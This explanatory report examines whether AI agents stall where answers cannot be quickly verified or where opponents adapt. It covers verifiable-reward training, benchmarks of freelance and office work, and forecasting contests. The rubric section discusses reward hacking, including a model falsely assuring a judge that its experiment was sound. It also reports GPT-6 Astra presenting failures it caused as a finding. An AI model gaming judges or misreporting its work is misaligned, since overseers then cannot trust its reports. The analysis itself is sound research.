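# Adversarial and unverifiable settings as a limit on AI agents

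## What the proposed limit says

AI agents are programs that use large language models to carry out tasks over many steps, with tools such as a command line, a code editor or a web browser. They now do very well at digital work that a computer can check, such as software that must pass tests, mathematics with a known answer or a formal proof, and research problems with a numerical score. One sceptical view is that this success will not carry over to settings where nothing can check an answer quickly, or where an opponent watches what the agent does and changes tactics to defeat it. Typical examples are bargaining, long campaigns against alert defenders, dealing with people who lie, and working towards a vague goal. This claim, called the proposed limit in this report, is a forecast of what agents will fail to do, based on an account of how they learned to do the tasks they now do well.

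### How a verifier trains a model

A verifier is a procedure that decides quickly and reliably whether an answer is right. It can be a test suite for a computer program, a proof checker for a theorem, or a script that checks numerical answers to a competition problem against an answer key. A task is unverifiable when no such procedure exists, because success is a matter of judgment or because people learn the outcome late or never.

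In reinforcement learning, a model makes an attempt, something scores it, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For language models, the score used to come mostly from a reward model, a second neural network that predicts which answers people would prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on training open language models, replaced the reward model with a verifier and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. An answer that passes the verifier's check gets a fixed positive reward, and any other answer gets zero. In both cases, the training software subtracts a penalty that grows as the model drifts from the version it started from.

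Suppose a model has to write a function that returns the second-largest distinct value in a list of numbers. The verifier runs two tests: the function must return 2 for [3, 1, 2] and 4 for [5, 5, 4]. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a version of the loop in which the model makes 16 attempts at each question. If four programs pass both tests, they score 1 and the other twelve score 0, leaving aside a second reward for correct formatting. The group average is then 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each program's "advantage" is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, which is roughly +1.73 for a program that passed and −0.58 for one that failed. The training software then adjusts the model's weights to make programs like the four that passed more likely and programs like those that failed less likely, and repeats the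 loop on new questions with the slightly better model.

Nobody shows the model a worked solution. DeepSeek ran the loop for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts at each question, for a total of about 5.3 million scored attempts. The model's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. At five minutes per attempt, a person would need more than two hundred working years to grade them all, which largely explains why the method favours checkable work.

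The same example shows how the loop can break. If all 16 programs fail or all 16 pass, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. If the second test were missing, a careless program that sorts the list and returns the next-to-last entry would pass, even though it wrongly returns 5 for the list 5, 5, 4. Training would then reinforce the bug. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats wrong solutions that pass the check as the method's only failure mode.

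### From a law of progress to a limit

Two essays from 2025 turned this mechanism into a rule for predicting where AI would advance. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei noted that some tasks are far easier to check than to solve, such as a sudoku. Others are harder to check. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it does people good takes years. Wei's "verifier's law" states that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He considers a task ideal when everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the results closely track quality, and solutions are easy to rank.

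In *Verifiability*, an essay from November of that year, Andrej Karpathy compared AI, which automates work that it can practise, with the computers of the 1980s, which automated work that people could specify as rules, such as bookkeeping. He argued that practice needs an environment that is resettable (a new attempt can begin), efficient (many attempts are possible) and rewardable (an automatic process can score each attempt). In his view, skill at anything else has to come from generalisation (abilities learned on checkable work happen to carry over) or from weaker methods such as imitation. He put creative and strategic work among the tasks that lag. A month later, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted, Karpathy called training on verifiable rewards the "de facto new major stage" in building a language model.

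Neither essay goes as far as the proposed limit. Wei's law is that AI will solve checkable tasks, which does not imply that it will fail at the others. Karpathy wrote only that progress on those lags. Wei also pointed out that people can make a task more checkable by preparing an answer key or thorough tests beforehand, so the set of checkable tasks can grow.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, has published a concrete list of what checkable tasks leave out. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and security, and ran AI models on the same tasks. They measured each model by its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since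 2019. The list, in an appendix to the paper, gives five ways in which METR's tasks differ from real ones.

Code scores every task, which restricts the form of a solution and removes much of the need for value judgments. No task involves another autonomous agent, whether partner or rival. Five tasks did call for code that would withstand an adversary, but they included no adversary that could respond. Few tasks make the agent ration a scarce resource, and few punish a single mistake the way chess does, where one blunder can lose the game. The environment mostly changes only when the agent acts on it.

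Negotiating a supply contract is the opposite in all five respects. No score at the end shows whether a better price was available, and the other side has its own aims. Time and goodwill are limited, a figure mentioned by mistake can't be taken back, and market prices move during the talks. The scarce resources and irreversible mistakes also prevent the repetition that Karpathy's idea of practice requires, since nobody can rerun the same negotiation ten thousand times with the same supplier. Kwa and colleagues offered their list as a caution that the trend on their tasks might not generalise, whereas the proposed limit predicts that it will not.

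### A lower level, a slower trend or a plateau

"Weak" in that prediction could mean a lower level, a slower trend or a plateau. If the time horizon on some kind of work is a tenth of the horizon on software, and both double every seven months, agents reach any given horizon in that work about 23 months later than in software, because a factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings. If the horizon on that work doubles only every fourteen months, the gap widens every year, but agents still reach every level eventually. Only a plateau, where the horizon stops growing whatever anyone tries, would be a lasting limit.

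Measurements so far suggest that AI agents' performance differs between domains in level rather than in rate of improvement. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with updates to May 2026, reports similar exponential trends in other domains at different absolute levels, and no sign that growth in the time horizon is slowing. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to spread over several orders of magnitude. At a pace of one doubling every seven months, a thousandfold gap would take ten doublings, or a little under six years, to close. Kwa and colleagues likewise found lower scores but no plateau on the "messier" of their tasks. However, code scored those tasks too, and none had a live opponent, so the result doesn't show what happens when agents face an opponent and code can't score their work. METR also regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable,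 so the current task suite can't track the trend much further.

### Three claims that can fail separately

The proposed limit bundles together three claims about why agents would stall, and any of them could be false while the others hold.

One argument for the limit is that without a verifier there is no training signal. DeepSeek's experience supports a moderate version of this. The company had no verifier for general helpfulness, so it trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers that another of its models had compared. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage, because longer use risked "reward hacking", in which a model learns to raise its score without doing the task better. This limited use still seems to have helped. On ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests with an AI judge, the score rose from 75.6 to 92.3 over the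 final stage, though the reward model had learned from comparisons in that test's prompt format, which may have inflated the result. *DeepSeek-R1* leaves scaling reinforcement learning on tasks without a reliable reward as an open challenge.

Researchers have since put much effort into substitutes for a verifier. The most common is a rubric, a list of explicit criteria that a language model checks one by one and adds up into a reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work in which a mix of verifiable and rubric rewards beat either alone. In *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards*, a talk on behalf of a company that sells training tools, Will Brown (2026) recommended taking a finished piece of work, such as a real code change, removing it, and training the model to reach the same end state. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*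 (2026) argues that training tolerates erroneous rewards. However, *Judging the Judges* (2026) cites studies in which single AI judges favoured answers for their position or length, and gave different scores when run again. Random variation between runs tends to average out over many attempts, but a consistent preference for long answers does not, and a model in training will learn to exploit it.

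So the claim is false in its absolute form. The training signal is still noisier and stops being useful sooner, which would lower agents' performance or slow its improvement. Performance would plateau only if models learned to fool each better judge as fast as it was introduced, and skill from checkable work stopped carrying over.

Another claim is that past data mislead when opponents adapt. The second-largest number in a list doesn't change from one day to the next, but spam does, because senders reword messages that get blocked. A filter trained on last year's spam therefore fails even though every label in its training data was right. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) observe in *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* that when several agents act at once, the behaviour of each becomes part of the environment for the others, so an agent that changes its behaviour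 also changes the environment it trained for.

Adapting opponents can make a task difficult for an agent even when the verifier is perfect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists games among the verifiable domains, since a win or a loss determines the reward, yet opponents in games constantly adapt. A test suite samples some inputs, while an opponent searches for an input that makes the agent fail, so an agent that performs well on average can still have a large exploitable weakness. The natural remedy is to include adapting opponents in training. If that works, the agent might lose to each new tactic and then recover, which would affect its level of performance, or it might recover slowly because new games against real opponents are scarce, which would affect the trend. Its performance would plateau if opponents kept finding weaknesses as fast as training repaired them. A flat win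 rate is poor evidence of a plateau, because the opponents may be improving too.

The remaining claim is that an agent that needs a specification fails when its goals are unclear. Brown's example is an agent that handles refunds, where it is unclear what handling one well would mean. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *QUBRIC*, found that open-ended questions yield vague rubrics, and that careless attempts to narrow the questions introduce invented references that no model can verify. Every answer then fails, and training stalls just as it does when all 16 programs fail their tests. They addressed this by rewriting the questions as concrete scenarios and deriving the criteria along with them, using key points from a "teacher" model, so the specification came from outside the model being trained.

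A vague goal is easy to confuse with a missing verifier. The diet has a precise goal, better health in a population, but no quick way to check whether it has been met. The refund has a vague goal, but the customer may know at once whether the outcome is acceptable. Of the three proposed obstacles, vague goals also look the least likely to cause a plateau, because an agent can ask what people want, as people do when given vague instructions. When Kwa and colleagues read through failed runs, they did notice that agents struggled where they had to seek out relevant information themselves. However, those were models from 2023 and 2024, and the observation describes their level of performance rather than its trend.

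### What hangs on it

The answer matters for how much danger to read into progress on software and research. Kwa and colleagues had dangerous uses in mind when they proposed the time horizon, among them autonomous weapons development and AI that copies itself outside human control, and many leading developers have committed to choosing their safeguards by measures of capability. If the limit holds, an agent might complete a month's worth of programming unaided and still be unable to carry through a hostile plan against people who notice and respond. Benchmarks would then overstate the danger. If the limit is only a delay, a developer who relied on it would relax precautions shortly before they were needed. (Whether a catastrophe would require outplaying people at all is a separate argument.)

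How severely a setting tests the limit depends on how fast and reliable the feedback is and whether anyone adapts against the agent. Unclear goals count as a feedback problem, since nobody can reliably score an attempt against an unstated goal.

| | Nobody adapts against the agent | Opponents adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, reliable feedback | Code with tests, formal proofs | Poker, Go, StarCraft |
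| Slow, noisy or missing feedback | Open-ended work, forecasts of world events | Trading, Diplomacy, bargaining, attacks on defended networks |

Open-ended work and Go are useful because each isolates one difficulty. An agent writing a report has no verifier but faces no opponent, while an agent playing Go faces an opponent but has a verifier. In the bottom right corner, a failure could come from either difficulty. Some settings fit their boxes imperfectly. A forecast's outcome may be indisputable but not known for a year. A trader sees a profit or loss within the day, but over so short a time the result depends far more on luck than on skill. An intruder in a computer network learns at once whether a stolen password works, but may never learn whether a defender noticed.

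## Open-ended work judged by people

Nobody can write a program that decides whether a floor plan, an advertisement or a research note is good enough to pay for, but the client wants the work to succeed. If the lack of such a program were enough to stop AI agents, their scores on these jobs should stay low.

### Messier tasks

Kwa and colleagues came closer to studying such work when they scored their longer tasks for "messiness". They listed 16 features that real work often has and tests often lack, such as a limited resource, a novel problem or an environment that changes during the task, and counted how many each task had. Tasks had 3.2 features on average, and none had more than 8. Among tasks that take people equally long, models succeeded about 8 percentage points less often for each additional feature. By that estimate, a model that completes 60% of tasks with three features would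 complete about 20% of equally long tasks with eight.

Success still rose at a similar pace on the messier and the cleaner tasks, but this comparison covers only the lower half of the scale, and few tasks came near the middle. The 8-point penalty also can't sensibly be extended further up the scale, because the success rate of the model in the example would reach zero before the eleventh feature.

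Some of the difficulty attributed to messiness may come from missing background knowledge. Kwa and colleagues also tested agents on a few of METR's internal coding tasks. Capable contractors who were new to the code took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers, and the agents performed about as well as expected from the contractors' times.

### Code that passes its tests

METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, compares automatic and human grading of the same code. METR gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early that year. The tasks had taken the projects' own maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the original programmers' tests, which it never saw, 38% of the time, give or take 19 points.

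METR staff then read 15 of the agent's submissions and judged that the project could accept none of them without substantial further work, not even the four that had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting or typing errors. One also had an error in the core function that the tests hadn't caught. METR guessed that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a submission that had passed. A maintainer had taken about three times as long to do the whole task, so the agent had done a good part of the job, leaving aside the time spent finding its mistakes.

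The missing verifier explains only some of this. A program can detect formatting and typing errors, but these tests didn't check for them. The two projects also have unusually strict standards, and METR used a basic agent with little tuning. Still, the comparison shows that a test pass rate can greatly overstate how much work is ready to use. METR suggested that agents might be improving at the softer requirements as fast as at the core code, while remaining behind on them, but it couldn't tell from 15 submissions by one model.

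### Freelance projects and office work in 2026

Evaluators have since tested much stronger models by having people judge whole pieces of work. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. They represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, or about 25 hours and $580 per project, according to *Remote Labor Index*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

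Three evaluators judge each project, and the majority decides. Scale Labs, one of the index's two developers, reports 94.4% agreement among evaluators. This figure is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks, because nearly every project failed when the index began. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time.

The best agent at the index's release had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3% and two Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, at 8.3% and 15.8%. Fable 5's score is equivalent to 38 projects, a sixfold rise in less than a year, but a client would still have turned down most of its work. Part of the rise comes from a better setup. Agents now had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications,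 and a second agent that criticised drafts until it approved them or the budget ran out. Fable 5's budget was $150 per project, against $50 for the others.

The index also undermines the time horizon as a measure of the delay. A time horizon is meaningful for software tasks because models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. The Center for AI Safety found no such decline across freelance projects. Models still couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. The delay on this kind of work therefore can't be expressed as a number of doublings.

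OpenAI's GDPval also relies on human judgment, but models have scored far higher on it. Professionals from 44 occupations compare a model's document, spreadsheet or slides with an expert's, without knowing which is which. At its launch in September 2025, the best model matched or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons. Agents scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index that autumn. Neither test has a verifier, so most of the difference must come from something else. GDPval's tasks are shorter and have clearer instructions, and few require an agent to operate 3D or video software.

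Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and experiment design. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models each got 11 tasks, about as much context as a new employee would have, and one attempt without help. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee. They warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, because the criteria that models miss may be the hard ones, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every one of those tasks.

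Most of the errors were errors of judgment. Even with many examples of Epoch's graphic style, Fable 5.1 produced a chart too crowded to read easily. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and capped their output length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page reports that the same model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems with checkable answers. The two percentages measure different things, but together they strongly suggest that performance is lower on work judged by people.

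Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found in November that six models in a newer round, including the two in the title, also fell short of Epoch's standard for employees, although those two led Epoch's combined index of AI benchmarks. But this test will tend to understate progress. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch has partly automated that step. If evaluators drop tasks once models master them, the average on the remaining tasks can stay flat while the amount of work that agents can take over grows.

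### Training with a rubric and a judge

Developers can train models on work like this by having a second model, the judge, score each attempt against a rubric. A person or another model first writes the criteria for a request and gives each one a weight. The judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria that were met. The training software can then use that reward as it would use a verifier's.

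Epoch's evaluators caught the mistake in GPT-6 Astra's pilot, but suppose a developer had trained a model on the same kind of task with the following rubric. Report A contains the same mistake. The author of report B noticed the missing answers, raised the output limit, ran the experiment again and reported only the second run.

| Criterion | Weight | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the question and the method | 2 | 2 | 2 |
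| Tests every model under the same conditions | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reports how many runs gave no answer | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Supports the main finding with numbers | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Names a limitation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 8 |

The misleading report, A, scores higher than the sound one, B, even though the judge has marked every line correctly. If two other attempts scored 6 and 4, the four scores would have an average of 7 and a standard deviation of about 2.24. Report A's advantage would be +1.34 and report B's +0.45, so training would push the model three times as hard towards the misleading report.

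The developer could add a criterion worth 3 points for checking whether missing answers came from the setup. Report B would then lead by 11 points to 10. But somebody has to foresee the problem, or find it afterwards by reading reports with perfect scores. The model may also learn to assure the reader that the setup was fine when it wasn't. A judge that reads only the report would accept this claim, because it would need the experiment's logs to find out that the claim was false. This would be reward hacking of the judge rather than a gap in the rubric, and a longer rubric wouldn't fix it.

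In a similar case from the Remote Labor Index, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was untextured and misshapen. The submission would have earned full marks on a criterion such as "includes a photorealistic picture".

### A critic that looks for one mistake

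No fixed rubric can list everything that might be wrong with a long piece of work. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, therefore trained a critic to pick out one likely error in each attempt. Their starting point is that an answer counts as correct only if it meets every criterion. Write R = 1 for a criterion that the answer meets and R = 0 for one that it fails. Then

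R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ = min(R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ),

because a single zero makes both sides zero. To show that an answer is wrong, it is enough to find one criterion that it fails.

In training, one model (the generator) writes an answer and a second model (the critic) identifies a likely error, such as a wrong date in a biography or an input that would break a program. An outside validator checks only that point. If the critic is right, it gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed. Both models learn from the result, so the critic keeps looking for the mistakes the current generator makes, and the generator learns to avoid them.

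Suppose a biography contains 27 factual claims, three of them false. Checking one claim at random would expose an error only one time in nine, so the generator would usually earn a reward for a flawed text. A critic that can pick out doubtful-looking claims will expose an error far more often with the same number of checks.

Wu and colleagues tried this on eight-sentence biographies with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Before training, 65.3% of its claims were correct. Training against a conventional reward model raised that to 72.3%, checking every claim raised it to 86.7%, and using the critic raised it to 88.9% with about 77,000 checks instead of 439,000. The number of correct claims per biography also rose, from 22.5 to about 24, so the generator didn't improve its accuracy by saying much less. On four-sentence biographies, training against the reward model lowered accuracy from 69.6% to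 65.4%. The method also worked for programming, where the critic proposes a test case and the validator runs it. It beat earlier programming methods on average while using 9% of the training data.

But the validator in the biography experiment compares claims with Wikipedia, so it can verify answers to small questions. The critic reduces the number of checks and chooses them well, but it doesn't supply a check where none exists. If it objected that a chart was too crowded, or that a biography left out the most important thing its subject did, the validator would have to make the same kind of judgment that made the task unverifiable. The accuracy score also doesn't measure whether the true claims are worth including.

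### Moving the obstacle into the judge

The Center for AI Safety built an AI agent to judge projects and found that it became less accurate as the models being judged improved. The agent opened the deliverables and decided, as a client would, whether to accept them. The Center set the cut-off so that the agent's pass rate on four older models matched the human rate of 3.3%. With the same cut-off on newer models, the agent accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where people accepted 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where people accepted 8.33%.

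The Center's explanation is that grading such work requires the same skills as doing it. To discover that the bathroom picture was fake, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect the geometry, and agents were still poor at operating such programs. GDPval's automated grader has a milder version of the problem. It agrees with human experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agree with one another.

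The size of the overestimate may matter less for training than it seems. Training that compares attempts within a group depends on which attempt is judged better, and the Center's judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did. But telling a strong model from a weak one is easier than telling apart two attempts by the same model. The Center also built its judge to score a benchmark, so the overestimate arose without any model being trained against the judge. Such training would probably increase the overestimate.

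On the other hand, if judges and workers depend on the same skills, better models should also make better judges. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer through its screen, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7%. A judge that can use design software competently would catch the fake bathroom. There is also some evidence that models find faults in finished work more easily than they avoid them. The Center observed that agents tend to be too optimistic about their own output, and that a separate critic agent improved their work.

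So the substitutes move the obstacle into the judge, where it is often smaller. Judges can improve wherever careful inspection reveals a work's faults, and this covers most of what went wrong in the freelance and office tests. The steep rise on the Remote Labor Index also makes a plateau on such work look unlikely, even allowing for the better setup. But careful inspection can't settle the quality of some work, such as a research plan whose value depends on results that nobody has yet. A rubric for such a plan can reward only the features that good plans have tended to share.

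## Forecasting world events

Forecasts of world events can be checked, but only after a delay. A January forecast of whether a central bank will cut interest rates in March requires judgment, but the answer is on record by April. Few events change because somebody predicted them, so forecasting is a way to test how delayed verification affects AI systems when there is no opponent.

### Scoring a probability

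Forecasters usually answer with a probability. The standard score for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score, (f − o)², where f is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast of a rate cut scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the bank cuts and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

If the event's true probability is p, the score a forecaster should expect is

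p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The second term is zero only when f equals p, so exaggerating worsens the expected score. The first term is the error that even a perfect forecaster can't avoid, because the outcome is partly chance. For an event with a 70% probability, it is 0.21.

Chance also makes each outcome weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Unlike a failed test of a program, an event that doesn't happen doesn't show that a 70% forecast was wrong. Suppose Ana says 70% and Ben says 60% on events that each have a 70% chance of happening. Ana's expected score is better by only 0.01 per question. On a single question, she beats Ben by 0.07 if the event happens and loses to him by 0.13 if it doesn't. It would take about 340 such questions for her expected lead to reach twice its standard error.

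### ForecastBench and its human baseline

A model may have been trained on the answer to a question about the past. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) is therefore a running contest made up only of questions about future events. Software writes the "dataset" questions from regularly updated statistics, for example whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% in a month. Each dataset question has up to eight deadlines, from a week to ten years away. The "market" questions come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability.

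The human benchmark is the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. They answered 200 questions in July 2024 and beat the best language model of the time (p < 0.001).

The superforecasters haven't answered any questions since 2024, while AI systems receive new ones every two weeks. The organisers therefore have to correct for how hard each set of questions was. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes their method. For a market question, they take the forecaster's Brier score and subtract the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. A negative result means the forecaster did better than the market. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that have resolved, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, so the superforecasters'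 adjusted score is −0.0173. Dataset questions have no market price, so the organisers use a statistical model to estimate the difficulty of each question and the skill of each forecaster together.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced that the best AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports no statistically significant difference in accuracy between these systems and the superforecasters. Under the assumption of equal accuracy, the p-value was 0.41 for a system from Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A high p-value means that the test failed to find a difference, which is weaker than evidence that none exists. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, a first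 for any AI, but the institute considered the overlapping error margins more consistent with parity than with a lead.

Parity came sooner than the Forecasting Research Institute had expected. Its *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* had given a central estimate of March or May 2027, depending on the scale used, though both error ranges began in early 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticized the comparison a few days later. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the result, but its main objection is sound, and the institute lists it as a caveat too. AI systems that keep improving are being compared with human forecasts from 2024, on different questions, using a statistical correction that becomes less reliable with time. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. They normally debate in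 teams, which forecast better than individuals.

The comparison can also be unfair to the model. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier update pointed out that a single model was competing with a crowd, whose median is usually more accurate than any one member. This is less of a problem for Cassi's system, which combines several models. The 2024 baseline is more accurate than a typical superforecaster, but probably less accurate than a team of them working together.

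The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. Results from that round would remove the two-year gap. The objection about teams will still apply if the participants again work alone.

### Copying the market

Good Judgment also suspected that some systems merely repeat the market. The forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) followed up in August by comparing 527 ForecastBench entries with the market on resolved questions. It found that 442 entries did reliably worse than the market, and that none did reliably better after correcting for the number of tests.

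Two entries came close, Cassi's system with an adjusted score of −0.0220 and the superforecaster median with −0.0173. Each would pass an ordinary significance test if considered alone (p = 0.004 and 0.017). Dominus argues that considering them alone is fair because other people had singled both out beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute had singled out because it was doing well on the same leaderboard.

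The test is also harder than Dominus implies by saying that the 442 did worse than the price they were given. The adjusted score uses the market price on the day forecasts were due. The price in the prompts was ten days older and somewhat less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0843 against 0.0767 on the same questions. An entry that copied the price from its prompt would therefore tend to score worse than the market. About a quarter of the entries on the public leaderboard beat the older price, though some of them will have done so by luck.

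Much of the skill AI models show on prediction-market questions comes from seeing the market price. ForecastBench tests simple models, without access to news, on the same questions with and without the price. On its Brier Index, a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always answers 50% scores 50. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but would have scored about 71 by submitting the price as their forecast. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some mentioned them in their reasoning.

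A market price combines the judgment of many people with money at stake, and even superforecasters beat it only narrowly, so matching it is no sign of weakness. But a system that relies on the price hasn't shown that it can judge events that have no market. In a *Financial Times* test described by Good Judgment, an AI system matched the market on US interest-rate decisions while relying heavily on market data. Good Judgment reports that superforecasters did better, for instance by staying at 100% for a cut in September 2025 when the market was in the low 90s. If the market stood at 92%, their correct forecast of 100% improved on its Brier score by 0.0064, and many more such decisions would be needed to establish an edge.

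### Professionals against bots

Metaculus, a forecasting site, runs a contest series called FutureEval in which ten professional forecasters and a large field of AI bots answer the same new questions in the same season, so the human baseline is current. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts, which prevents the easiest form of copying. Metaculus then combines the ten professionals into one team and the ten best bots into another, and compares the two teams on about a hundred questions.

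The score compares the logarithms of the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. Zero means they were equally accurate, and a negative score means the professionals did better. On a yes-or-no question, the bots would score −20 if they gave the actual outcome 57% and the professionals gave it 70%. The figures below come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* and, for the latest season, Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

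| Season | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | (p = 0.935) |

If the professional forecasters and the bots were equally good, a gap at least as large as the summer's would occur by chance more than 90% of the time. The professionals have still finished ahead every season, but the number who individually beat every bot fell from nine in the spring to four of the ten in the summer.

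Between the summers of 2024 and 2025, the bots' score against the professionals did not improve and may have worsened, even though language models improved a great deal. In mid-2025 this could have served as evidence for the proposed limit, but by the next comparison, in early 2026, the bots had closed nearly the whole gap. The uncertainty intervals on the early results were wide enough to be consistent with steady progress, which is a reason for caution about other flat trends based on a hundred questions.

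In the spring results, Metaculus found the bots ahead on questions with a numerical answer (+3.47) and behind on yes-or-no (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02). But there were only 21 numerical and 9 multiple-choice questions, and Metaculus advises against giving these differences much weight.

Bots also enter the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament of about fifty questions. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's July post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Forecasters on Metaculus then gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that by 20 August a bot called laertes was in first place and bots held five of the top ten spots. Those standings were provisional, and luck strongly affects rankings based on only about fifty questions.

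De Neufville, a forecaster, had written a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now works with Preseen, so he isn't a neutral observer, but he has publicly changed his mind.

### How a forecasting system works

In Cassi's system, one model breaks a question into sub-questions and writes search queries. The software retrieves recent material and discards anything old or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts from the rest, and a final model uses their reasoning to produce a probability.

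Suppose the question is whether a national rail strike will begin before the end of the month. The sub-questions might be whether the union has voted, how much notice the law requires, and how often such votes have led to a strike. Three models give forecasts of 35%, 40% and 70%. The final model detects that the third relied on an article about last year's dispute, so it gives that forecast little weight and produces 38%, compared with a plain average of 48%.

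Finding the right information seems to matter most. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on another such system, argues that search is the most critical component. *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus's synthesis of its own analyses and about 80 outside works, reports that the system's Brier score was 3.6 times worse without search in a live test. It also reports that prize-winning bots in late 2025 called a language model about 28 times per question, compared with 7 times for the others. Many developers also adjust the final number. For example, if events to which a bot gives 70% happen 80% of the time, a simple formula can move its forecasts further from 50% to match.

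De Neufville thinks this kind of work replaces much of what people call judgment. Human forecasters often fall back on judgment because the full analysis would take too long, but an AI system can do the analysis. For one Cup question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic from the electoral board's documents. De Neufville writes that a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week.

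The choice of model has mattered more than the scaffolding around it. The Metaculus synthesis found that simple bots with a single prompt could reach the top five in early tournaments if they used one of the best models available. The best general models gained about 0.9 points a month on its scale, and good scaffolding added about as much as nine months of that progress. So forecasting skill has come largely as a by-product of better general models. Karpathy's account of verifiability allowed for skill to carry over from checkable work in this way, but the proposed limit depends on little of it carrying over.

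### A ceiling at the human level

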